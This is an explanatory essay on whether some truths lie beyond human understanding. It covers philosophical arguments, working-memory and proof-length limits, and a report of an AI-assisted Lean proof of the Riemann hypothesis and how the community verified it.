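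So neither method will ever lead to P. The last step is the weakest, because physicists have often introduced concepts that look nothing like what they observed, such as curved space-time. McGinn could answer that curved space-time is still the wrong sort of thing to explain an experience. But he can't know what sort of thing would be right without knowing a good deal about P, and Boudry and colleagues point out that, on his own theory, he shouldn't be able to know that much.

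Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, make a different objection. They distinguish being unable to find the true theory of something from finding it but being unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn claims that people can't find the theory, but much of the evidence in his later work is about bewilderment: "The head spins in theoretical disarray". How intuitive a theory feels is poor evidence of whether it is true. Physicists are bewildered when they try to imagine a particle in two places at once, yet their theory predicts very accurately what the particle will do, and for centuries people felt that they understood how the sun goes round the earth.

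This is right about bewilderment, but it is a weaker objection to McGinn's four steps, which are about where concepts come from. Vlerick and Boudry also say in a footnote that they have not shown that the human mind is open to everything.

Their distinction leaves out a case in between. One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one, but we can still count its edges. A square has 4 corners and 4 edges. If we slide a copy of the square in a new direction and join each corner to its copy, we get a cube, with 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 edges. A cube has 8 corners, so repeating this gives a tesseract with 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Anyone who follows this understands why there are 32, and can work out that the five-dimensional version has 80. They pass Hills's test of handling a new case even though they still can't picture a tesseract.

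People can have a true theory without an intuitive grasp of it in two very different ways. A physicist who can't imagine a particle in two places can still explain quantum theory, extend it and say where it would fail. This is normal in science, and there is no reason to fear more of it. Süel's team had an equation that worked, but they couldn't explain it, extend it or say where it would fail. People worry that machines will leave us in this second situation.

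Chomsky would say that even the physicist has settled for less than people once hoped. In the seventeenth century, understanding a motion meant explaining it as one thing pushing another, as the parts of a clock do. Newton's gravity acted across empty space with nothing pushing. Newton himself thought this absurd, and he never found the cause. In Chomsky's account, Newton's successors gave up trying to understand the world itself and sought only theories they could understand.

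Chomsky thinks how gravity acts across empty space may be a permanent mystery. But someone who can use gravity to explain the tides, and say how they would change if the moon were heavier, surely understands why there are tides. Einstein later eliminated the instant action across empty space without returning to a mechanical explanation. People seem to have wanted the wrong kind of explanation until a later generation learned to look for a better one.

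### Scent trails and sentences

A paramecium, a single-celled organism, has no concept of a question, let alone answers to questions about the universe. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether people similarly lack tools of thought as fundamental as the question. He is interested in limits that people can't describe. This excludes the limit in Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements unproved, because people can describe that limit precisely.

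Wolpert offers several reasons to expect that some things are beyond human understanding. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have given people the brain that used the least energy while still keeping them alive. He also argues from statistics that billions of other species have lived on earth, and none of them could fully understand nature. By a rule of the mathematician Laplace, if something has been true in all n cases so far, the chance that it will be true in the next case is (n + 1)/(n + 2). When n is in the billions, this is practically 1, which would mean that humans almost certainly can't fully understand nature either. Wolpert calls the argument crude, but its flaw is more serious than that, because the same calculation would show that people can't do long division, since no other species can.

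Wolpert's most interesting argument is about the form of mathematics. Every proof and equation people have written is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human speech has the same form, and people developed it to gossip and to boast about the hunt. It may be just good luck that symbols of this kind can describe all of physical reality, or mathematics may seem to fit nature so well because people notice only the part of nature that it fits. Wolpert compares people to an ant that can describe the world only in scent trails and thinks it is lucky that scent trails are all the world requires.

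A finite string of zeros and ones can record a photograph or a symphony as accurately as anyone likes. It can also record everything in an AI model, which is a very long file of numbers. If finite strings can't represent some part of reality, then today's AI systems can't have captured it either, and this limit would not separate them from us. Wolpert also considers stranger successors, including machines more powerful than any present computer could be. He expects minds well beyond ours within 50 to 100 years and suggests that we ask them.

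Wolpert points out that his own essay is a finite string of English symbols, so by its own argument it may be missing something that would refute it. He replies that scientists don't abandon a conclusion just because some unknown fact might overturn it. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, we shouldn't believe in truths we can't conceive of just because they might exist.

Donald Davidson thought the extreme version of this possibility made no sense. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), he asks what would persuade us that a creature had a language and a way of thinking that we could not translate into ours. We would have to work out what its noises meant, and we could only begin by assuming that it was right about obvious things, such as whether it was raining. If this worked, we would have started to translate, and if it never worked, we would have no reason to think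 the noises were a language. So nothing could count as evidence of a wholly untranslatable language.

Davidson also considers a chain of interpreters. Suppose we can talk to someone from Saturn, who tells us that he understands someone from Pluto, whose language we can't translate. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. The same doubt applies when an AI summarizes an idea that it says people could not fully understand.

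Davidson has a good argument against total difference, but the cognitive horizon doesn't require that. An AI could speak excellent English, agree with us about nearly everything, and still have a theory that we can't follow. Davidson also tried to cover partial failures of translation, by arguing that we can never sharply separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. That argument is less convincing when people have no beliefs about the theory to compare with the AI's.

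Even if we could never recognise such a way of thinking, it wouldn't follow that there couldn't be one. Nagel illustrates this by imagining that one of his nine-year-olds takes up philosophy and wonders whether there are truths that none of them could ever understand. Davidson's view seems to imply that this nine-year-old is talking nonsense, but the nine-year-old would be right. We could also have evidence other than translation. If an AI kept building devices that worked but could not explain to anyone how it had designed them, we would have good reason to think it knew something we didn't.

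### Universal explainers

The boldest case against a permanent limit comes from David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who helped to found the theory of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any mind can. Part of his argument relies on a well-known fact about computers:

- Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run.
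- The human brain is a universal computer, and thinking is something like running a program.
- Therefore another mind could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both.

Deutsch also thinks that believing part of the world is beyond human explanation amounts to believing in magic. According to Scientific American's *Is science infinite?*, he told Horgan that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". The comparison with magic is unfair to McGinn and Nagel, who believe that everything has a natural explanation and doubt only that people can understand every such explanation.

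Chomsky answers Deutsch that progress can be infinite without being unlimited. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is in Greek. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that science must eventually cover everything because it never stops. But Deutsch claims that people are universal, and a universal computer can run every program, including programs that produce Greek sentences.

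But a person can run a program without understanding what it does. To act as a universal computer, a person has to read a symbol, look up an instruction in a table, write another symbol and move along one square. A patient nine-year-old can do this, so Nagel's people are universal computers too. With enough paper, they could run by hand a program that reasons about relativity, but none of them would learn any relativity from it. John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book but understands no Chinese. Philosophers still argue about whether the man and the rule book together understand Chinese, but hardly anyone thinks the man alone does.

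Deutsch thinks that explaining takes creativity as well as following rules, and he believes that creativity is universal too. But there is no theorem about creativity like the one about computers, and nobody understands creativity well enough to prove one. The evidence for his view is mainly the success of science so far, which we would also expect if human understanding had a limit that science hadn't reached yet.

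Even if he is right, a limit on time could stop people from understanding something just as surely as a limit on concepts. A person who carried out one step every second, day and night, for eighty years would complete about 2.5 billion steps, which an ordinary computer chip can do in a second or so. If an explanation took ten thousand years to learn, no one with a normal lifespan could learn it, though logic would not rule it out.

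The difference matters more for humanity as a whole, because a limit of time has remedies that would not help the rat. Somebody may find a shorter explanation, people may divide the long one among themselves, or they may learn to live longer.

### Tools, colleagues and AI

Boudry and colleagues think the mysterians underestimate people by imagining a single brain with no tools. They describe alien anthropologists who visit the earth 40,000 years ago and report that its inhabitants will never understand curved space-time, because they evolved among medium-sized objects that move slowly. Human brains have hardly changed since then, but physicists came to understand curved space-time with instruments, mathematics and a great deal of collaboration. If science does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect it to be more like a swamp than a wall, with progress getting slower and more expensive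 but never quite stopping.

The story shows how easily an observer could have underestimated people. It doesn't show that human understanding has no limit, because a list of things that people once found incomprehensible but now understand can't include anything they will never understand. Boudry and colleagues also demand that anyone who calls a problem permanently unsolvable show that no possible combination of tools would help. Nobody could show that, which is a good reason not to believe McGinn's claim that consciousness is beyond us. But it isn't a reason to believe that people can understand everything, and Boudry and colleagues accept that some theories may never be fully understood.

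The tools they list include computers, which do calculations about the climate that no scientist could do unaided. If computers count, an AI presumably counts too, and then people might seem to understand whatever their AI understands. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave this idea some support in 1998, when they argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. They imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember, including the address of a museum. They say Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. That may be right, but Otto can read his notes and knows what to do with an address. If the notebook contained a proof in a language he couldn't read, few people would say he understood the proof.

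Whether a tool extends human understanding depends on what it gives people. X-ray film makes something invisible visible, and the doctor still has to interpret the picture. A calculator does long division for someone who knows what division is. Probably no single physicist understands everything that went into the discovery of the Higgs boson, but somebody understands each part and can explain it to the others. An AI could extend human understanding in these ways if it put its findings in a form people could reason with. How often it can do that depends partly on whether people can learn its concepts. If it gives only a conclusion, and no person understands the step that matters, people have learned a fact without understanding why it is true, though the AI may understand why.

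A person and an AI might together count as a system that understands something, even if the person does not understand it alone. The small boy whose house burned down could, together with his father, have answered most questions about the wiring. Without his father, he would still have seen nothing wrong with the cable behind the neighbours' fridge.

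## How can a reason be too long or complex for people to follow?

People can understand every concept in an explanation and still be unable to follow it. Some explanations have too many parts to consider at once. Others have easy steps, but more of them than anyone could read in a lifetime. Psychologists have measured the first limit, and logicians have proved theorems about the second.

### Four things at once

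Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment, such as the figures in a sum. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven items. Nelson Cowan reviewed the later evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) and concluded that the true limit averages about four *chunks*, which are groups of items that a person treats as one thing. Hardly anyone can repeat the digits 149162536496481 after a single look, but someone who notices that they are the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9 can do it easily, because they then form one chunk.

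Cowan's figure applies when experimenters stop people from forming new chunks, for example by showing the items very briefly. Other psychologists get estimates of six or seven. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, ran five experiments on tasks that the two sides favour. They concluded that the tasks measure the same capacity, and that the lower estimates miss one unit, which people use to remember what to do with the items. The difference between the estimates hardly matters for a proof with thousands of lines.

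To understand an explanation, people also have to see how its parts affect one another. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by Graeme Halford of the University of Queensland and three colleagues, tested how many parts people can manage. Participants saw graphs of invented data about everyday subjects such as cakes. All 30 were academics or graduate students who were used to reading this type of graph. A graph might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. That involves two variables, freshness and flavor. Icing adds a third if the difference between chocolate and carrot is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones. Fat content adds a fourth if icing increases that difference more for rich cakes than for low-fat ones. Participants had to complete a sentence so that it described the graph correctly.

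Nobody could get the answer by considering only some of the variables, so it was hard to split a problem into smaller ones. The researchers also tried to rule out that people were struggling just because there were more bars and words. They compared each three-variable problem with a pair of two-variable problems that had the same total number of bars, and did the same for three and four variables.

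Halford's experiment gave people problems they had not seen before. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. "Everything fell apart and I had to go back," one participant said of the four-variable problems, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005). The experiment measured what people can take in at once. But people can also work out things they can't take in at once, such as the fact that a five-dimensional cube has 80 edges. Halford therefore goes too far when he says in the same piece that people could not understand a world with five dimensions.

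With more time, people can get around the limit by dealing with the parts of a problem one after another or by learning bigger chunks. In the 1950s, Sidney Smith taught himself to rename groups of binary digits (101 became 5, for example) and could then repeat about forty binary digits in a row. Inyushin (2026), in *Representational recoding and capacity limits*, uses Smith's experiment to argue that learning puts more information into each chunk without increasing the number of chunks.

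However, chunking hides how the variables it combines are related. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation between three variables, but a driver reads it from one needle on a dial. *Planning Following Stroke* points out that someone who thinks only of the needle can't work out how the velocity would change if the same journey took longer. To do that, they have to unpack the chunk into distance and time. An expert can usually do this, but someone who got the chunk from a machine might not be able to.

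### A proof that nobody could write down

A reader can follow an explanation one step at a time if each step involves only three or four things, but it may still have too many steps. In a proof, the number of steps depends heavily on what the statements can be about. In first-order logic, the standard logic of textbooks, a statement can be about all numbers. In second-order logic it can also be about all sets of numbers, and in third-order logic about all sets of those sets.

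The logician Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving up one level can shorten proofs by almost any amount. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, gives the exact statement. Choose any function g that a computer could calculate, however fast it grows. Then there are infinitely many theorems of arithmetic for which

k > g(l)

where k is the length of the shortest proof at one level and l is the length of the shortest proof at the next level up. Suppose we choose g(l) = 10ˡ. If one of these theorems has a proof of 100 lines at the higher level, its shortest proof at the lower level has more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

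The philosopher George Boolos gave a concrete example in "A Curious Inference" (1987). He used bare symbols, but the argument is easier to read with numbers and a colour:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
- 1 is green.
- If x is green, then x + 1 is green.
- Therefore f(5, 5) is green.

The first three lines define a function that grows extremely fast. If we write its values in rows, row 1 contains f(1, 1), f(1, 2) and so on, and goes up in twos: 2, 4, 6, 8. In row 2 each number is double the one before: 2, 4, 8, 16. In row 3 each number is 2 to the power of the one before: 2, 4, 16, 65,536, then a number with 19,729 digits. Row 4 begins 2, 4, 65,536. Its fourth number, f(4, 4), is a tower of powers (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) with 65,536 twos in it, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

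A first-order proof has to show, in effect, that 1 is green, so 2 is green, so 3 is green, and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos proved that in a standard textbook system, any first-order proof of the conclusion has at least f(4, 4) symbols. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes Boolos's comment that writing down such a proof is "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility" for any creature or device.

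Yet most people see quite quickly that f(5, 5) must be green. They take for granted that anyone who counts up from 1 will eventually get to it, however large it is. First-order logic has no way to express the idea of everything that one can reach by counting, but second-order logic does:

- Call a set *inductive* if it contains 1 and if, whenever it contains a number, it also contains the next one.
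- Let N be the set of numbers that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
- The green numbers form an inductive set, so every number in N is green.
- All of row 1 is in N, because the row starts with 2 and goes up in twos.
- If all of row n is in N, then so is all of row n + 1. It starts with 2, which is in N. To get each later number, we take the number before it, which is in N, and look up that position in row n, where everything is in N.
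- So every row is in N, including f(5, 5), which is therefore green.

This takes about a page to write out in full, and nobody has to know how large f(5, 5) is. Computers have the same trouble with the argument as people do. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic. The programs could not solve it unaided, but several needed only the definitions of two concepts to find a short proof and work out the intermediate steps. The researchers defined an inductive set and what it means for f(x, y) to belong to every such set.

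Ketland's 2005 paper gives examples from everyday life. If 100 people live in 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. Anyone can see this by comparing the two numbers. But a first-order proof that refers only to people and houses, not to numbers or sets, would probably need more than 100 million symbols. Written the same way, even the sentence "There are at least one million books in Cambridge University library" would be about ten kilometres long.

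A proof may be too long to read only because of the terms its author used. Somebody may find a concept that reduces most of it to a few lines, which weakens any argument that people can never understand a machine's result because its proof is enormous. But people would have to learn the concept and accept its assumptions. For example, the short proof of Boolos's inference relies on assumptions about sets that the long one doesn't need.

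Some long proofs have no short version. Suppose that in some system for arithmetic, every theorem with n symbols had a proof of at most g(n) symbols, for some g that a computer could calculate. A program could then decide whether any statement was a theorem by checking whether any string of up to g(n) symbols was a proof of it. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. So in any such system, even the shortest proofs of some quite short theorems are unimaginably long. Adding concepts to the system can shorten some of these proofs, but there will still be other theorems with the same problem.

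But no machine could write out those proofs either. A proof gives machines an advantage over people only if it is short enough for a computer to produce and too long for a person to read. The first version of the Riemann proof was in this range, at 17 million lines, and a 76,000-line version followed within a week.

### Facts with no shorter reason

The digits 149162536496481 make one chunk because a short rule produces them. Mathematicians measure this by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits. A million digits of 010101… have low complexity. So do the first million digits of pi, which look random but come from a short program. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the full list can print the results of a million coin tosses.

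Most strings, like the coin tosses, can't be shortened much, and we can prove this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 digits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

It is not surprising that coin tosses have no pattern. Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who worked at IBM, found the same lack of pattern in arithmetic. Imagine writing a computer program by tossing a coin for each digit. The program may eventually stop, or it may run for ever. Chaitin's number Ω (omega) is the probability that it stops:

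Ω = the sum of 2^(−length of p), for every program p that stops

This works for programming languages in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. If the only programs that stopped were 0 and 110, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8, which is 0.101 in binary.

For any real programming language, the first 1,000 binary digits of Ω would be enough to work out which programs of up to 1,000 digits ever stop. We could run all possible programs side by side and, each time one stopped, add its share to a running total. Eventually the total would agree with the digits we had been given. Any program of up to 1,000 digits that was still running would never stop, because its share would push the total too high. Knowing which programs stop would settle many mathematical conjectures, since we can often write a program that looks for an exception and stops only if it finds one.

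Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs stop, so no program can print all the digits of Ω. Chaitin proved the stronger result that a set of axioms can settle only about as many digits of Ω as it takes to write the axioms down. Proving a thousand more digits requires roughly a thousand digits' worth of new axioms, which is hardly better than assuming the answer. He described such facts as "true for no reason". That is slightly too strong, because the digits depend on which programs stop, but no reason for them is much shorter than the digits themselves.

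A superintelligence that runs on a computer would face the same limit with Ω that we do. Ω therefore doesn't support the idea that a superintelligence would know things we can't, although people sometimes use it to suggest this. A superintelligence could adopt new axioms, but so could people, and neither would have a reason to choose the right ones.

### A simple rule with no known short cut

Low complexity doesn't guarantee an easy explanation. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule for producing the next row. In the one that Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls rule 30, each new cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is 0, the new cell is 1 when at least one of the other two is 1. If the left neighbour is 1, the new cell is 1 only when the other two are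 both 0. Starting from a single 1, with 0s on both sides for ever, the first five rows are:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

A child could continue this pattern on squared paper. The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and further down it looks like a series of coin tosses. The obvious way to find its millionth digit is to work out all the rows before it, which means filling in about a trillion cells.

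In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes systems that are like Strogatz's inscrutable programs, in that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. He calls this *computational irreducibility*. He thinks it is common in nature and that AI can't get around it either.

As part of his evidence, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, showing it the top half of each pattern and asking for the bottom half. It usually got the simple regions right and the complicated ones only vaguely right. One fairly small network can't show what every AI would do, and Wolfram's general principle is a hypothesis he has not proved. In 2019 he was offering a prize for settling whether there is a shortcut for computing the middle column of rule 30.

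Even an irreducible system can have features that are easy to understand, which Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. Much of science consists of finding such features. In rule 30, for example, every row from the third on begins 1, 1, 0. The first cell has a 1 above it to the right and only 0s elsewhere above it, so it is 1. The second has a 1 directly above it and a 0 to the left of that, so it is also 1. The third has a 1 directly above it and another to the left of that, so it is 0. We therefore know how the millionth row begins, and why, without working out the rows in between.

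If the middle column really has no shortcut, a computer can find its millionth digit much sooner than a person can, but it won't have a better explanation. The only explanation is that the rule produces that digit.

### Yampolskiy's two impossibilities

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses results of this kind to argue that people will never understand some of what advanced AI does. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* claims that some decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. It also claims that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

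His example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation could list all hundred facts and all the network's internal numbers, which would help nobody, or it could name only the two most important facts. He considers the shorter explanation inaccurate because the other 98 facts also contributed. He uses the counting argument about strings to show that some explanations can't be shortened without loss.

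The counting argument is sound, but it shows only that some strings are incompressible, not that the reasons for an AI's decisions are among them. A network that has learned anything general from its data has found some regularity there, and regularities make compression possible.

The definition of accuracy causes more trouble. Suppose an applicant needs 50 points for a loan and starts with 70. She loses 18 for missed payments and 12 for her debts, and the other 98 facts together can change her score by at most 3 points. Her final score is between 37 and 43, so the bank refuses her. Without the missed payments, she would have had at least 55 and got the loan. An explanation that mentions only the payments and the debts leaves out 98 facts, but it gives the reason for the refusal and shows what would change it. Now suppose instead that each of the 98 facts costs her a third of a point. Together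 they cost her nearly 33 points, and any explanation that mentions only two of them is misleading.

Yampolskiy's argument depends on the second kind of case, but his definition of "unexplainable" covers both. By that standard, "faulty wiring" doesn't explain a house fire, because it leaves out the weather and the curtains. He also concludes that no explanation of anything non-trivial can be both accurate and understandable. The one-page proof of Boolos's inference is a counterexample, since it leaves nothing out.

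Yampolskiy has two further arguments. The first is that nobody has ever scored above 250 on an IQ test, so any concept that needs a higher score is out of human reach. But IQ scores compare people with one another, and concepts don't have required scores. A good explanation can also make a concept easier, which is why ordinary students can learn the calculus that Newton had to invent. The second argument matches an AI's decisions with mathematical statements, and explanations of those decisions with proofs. Since Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system, some decisions would have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that the matching need not preserve what the decisions mean. Also, a computer reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, so there is always a complete record of how it got there, though the record may be very long.

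Only his argument about length holds up. Some complete explanations will be too long for anyone to read, and some of those will have no adequate short version. How many depends on what AI systems turn out to do, which we can't learn from the theorems he relies on.

### A horizon made of heat

Xiu Li, a researcher at the technology company ByteDance, tries to derive a limit on understanding from physics. In *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, the human limit *B* on the complexity of a single step comes from Landauer's principle, by which erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat. A mind with a limited supply of power can therefore erase only so many bits in a given time:

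B ≈ power × time / (k_B T ln 2)

Here T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. According to the abstract, the paper proves this limit, but in the body the limit is a postulate, and the "Intelligence Horizon" is a definition that uses it.

Li puts the power of the human brain at about 20 watts. At body temperature, the formula then allows nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The original Riemann proof comes to perhaps ten billion bits, so a person could take it in within two trillionths of a second if heat were the only limit. People are far below this limit, so something else must stop them from reading the proof.

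The paper also uses the wrong measure of complexity. It defines the complexity of a step as the length of the shortest program that gets from the start to the result, however long that program takes to run. By this definition, going straight from the first row of rule 30 to the millionth is a very simple step, because the program is only a few lines long. Li's example has the same problem. He says a superintelligence could directly know how a trillion molecules will move, while people could see only an opaque process. But if the laws of motion are simple and deterministic, a short program containing them gets from the starting positions to the final ones, so the step counts as simple for people too.

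Li's condition for understanding is a chain of steps that are each simple enough for a person. Anything a computer has worked out meets this condition, because computers work in very small steps. But following them all would take too long, and a reader, like the boy with his faulty wiring, could accept every step and still not understand the result. People need a chain that is short enough to keep track of, in terms they can use on new cases.

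Whether such a chain exists depends on the concepts people have, which Li's argument treats as fixed. He concludes that a fixed observer must find a machine's predictions harder to interpret as they get closer to the best possible. But physicists before and after Newton were different observers in this sense, although their brains used the same amount of power. A useful measurement of *B* would have to come from people who had already spent years learning the relevant concepts, and it would probably change each time somebody invented a better concept.

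## What happened when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines?

Fifty years before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians already had a proof they couldn't read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, using about 1,200 hours of computer time. Suppose some maps need five colours, and consider the smallest of them. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand small patterns of regions. They also showed that if a map containing any of these patterns needs five colours, so does some smaller map. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours. People worked out the list of patterns, much of it by hand, but a computer dealt with the patterns one by one, and nobody could check that part without another computer.

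In "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance" (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-color theorem had made mathematics partly empirical. He thought that mathematicians must be able to go through a proof from beginning to end and convince themselves of it, and nobody could do that with this one. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they believed that a computer in Illinois had worked properly, which people learn from experience, as they do in physics.

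Tymoczko also imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, a genius who begins to leave out his proofs, saying that they are too long but that he has checked them himself. His colleagues can reconstruct only some of them, but they trust him so much that they start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko asked how different this is from accepting "the computer says."

Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. Human checking also depends on experience, and it can go wrong. Alfred Kempe published a readable proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. Mathematicians have since cut the list of patterns to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a program check an entire proof of the theorem step by step. Mathematicians no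 longer doubt the result, but people still can't read the proof.

In that case, people had the ideas and a computer did the tedious work, whereas an AI had many of the ideas for the Riemann hypothesis proof, and the tedious work of checking it convinced people.

### What the hypothesis states

The zeta function takes a number s and adds up infinitely many fractions:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

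When s is 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that one can get the same total by multiplying, with one factor for each prime number:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this works because any whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. The first factor covers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the second covers 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying them gives every number built from 2s and 3s once. So although the sum isn't defined in terms of primes, it contains information about them.

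The sum has no total when s is 1 or less, but mathematicians can extend the function to almost all complex numbers. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it can be plotted as a point on a plane. The function equals zero at some of these points. It is easy to prove that −2, −4, −6 and so on are zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859, is that all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line.

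If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from the expected number, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). A standard formula predicts 50,849,235 primes below a billion, which is 1,701 more than the actual 50,847,534. The hypothesis implies that the error at a billion can't be more than about 26,000. For every larger number, it limits the error to not much more than that number's square root. A single zero off the line would mean much bigger errors for some larger numbers.

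### Four checks in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. He had planned since his student days to work on the problem, and he wrote that solving it felt partly like a loss. He released the proof without a paper, only as code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. Alpöge had steered the work towards a promising analogy, but Claude then went into areas of number theory that he said he hadn't mastered, so no human author could have explained the whole argument.

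Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof from an AI. Torres notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the checks on Alpöge's files correspond to these questions. Lean's users published their answers the day after the release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

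**Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis?** *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the statement that the files prove in Lean's notation. In words, if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. To know what the files prove, people have to understand this statement and the definitions behind it, but not the rest of the 17 million lines. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes how they added the statement to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. They did this before the proof existed, so nobody could have written the statement to fit the proof.

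**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people ran all the files without errors, and they all obtained the same exported proof.

An author could redefine a key term somewhere in the 175,187 files so that a hard theorem becomes an easy one. To check for this, the community wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

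**Is the proof valid?** Lean has a core program, called the kernel, that accepts or rejects each step. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and an AI might find such a bug, perhaps by accident. So people also ran independently written checkers in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. The fastest checker took three minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. An author can also add an unproved assumption to a Lean proof, but Sutherland found that Alpöge's theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

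Tymoczko would presumably still call this evidence empirical, since it depends on computers working correctly. But a single bug or faulty chip could no longer explain the result. "Simon says" doesn't fit very well, because Simon's colleagues had only his word, whereas every step of Claude's proof is public. People have to rely on the checkers, but a checker is a far simpler program than Claude, so its reliability is easier to establish.

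The checks told nobody how the proof works. Buzzard remarked that nobody yet knew why the theorem is true.

### How long is the proof really?

Many reports repeated the claim in Alpöge's note that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said this was a joke. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had decided he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he made the document as long as possible. "I find big number extremely hilarious," he wrote. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, most of which Alpöge expected to be unnecessary.

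The Lean files run to 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of their contents. That is about seven times as long as Mathlib. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that only one of the files contained any comments, and that volunteers working to map and trim the proof found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of which are established theories that a mathematician would cite in a line of an ordinary paper but that nobody had yet put into Mathlib.

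The volunteers then tried deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. This removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Nearly all the code contributed to the proof, even if in a very roundabout way, so shortening the proof meant rewriting it.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted *grh-lean*, a short rewritten proof he had made with colleagues and Claude. It has two editions. The compact one has about 76,000 lines of code, nearly 230 times shorter than the original. The readable one has about 300,000 lines, plus extensive explanation. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the compact edition and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it proves exactly the same theorems as the original and that six kernels accepted it.

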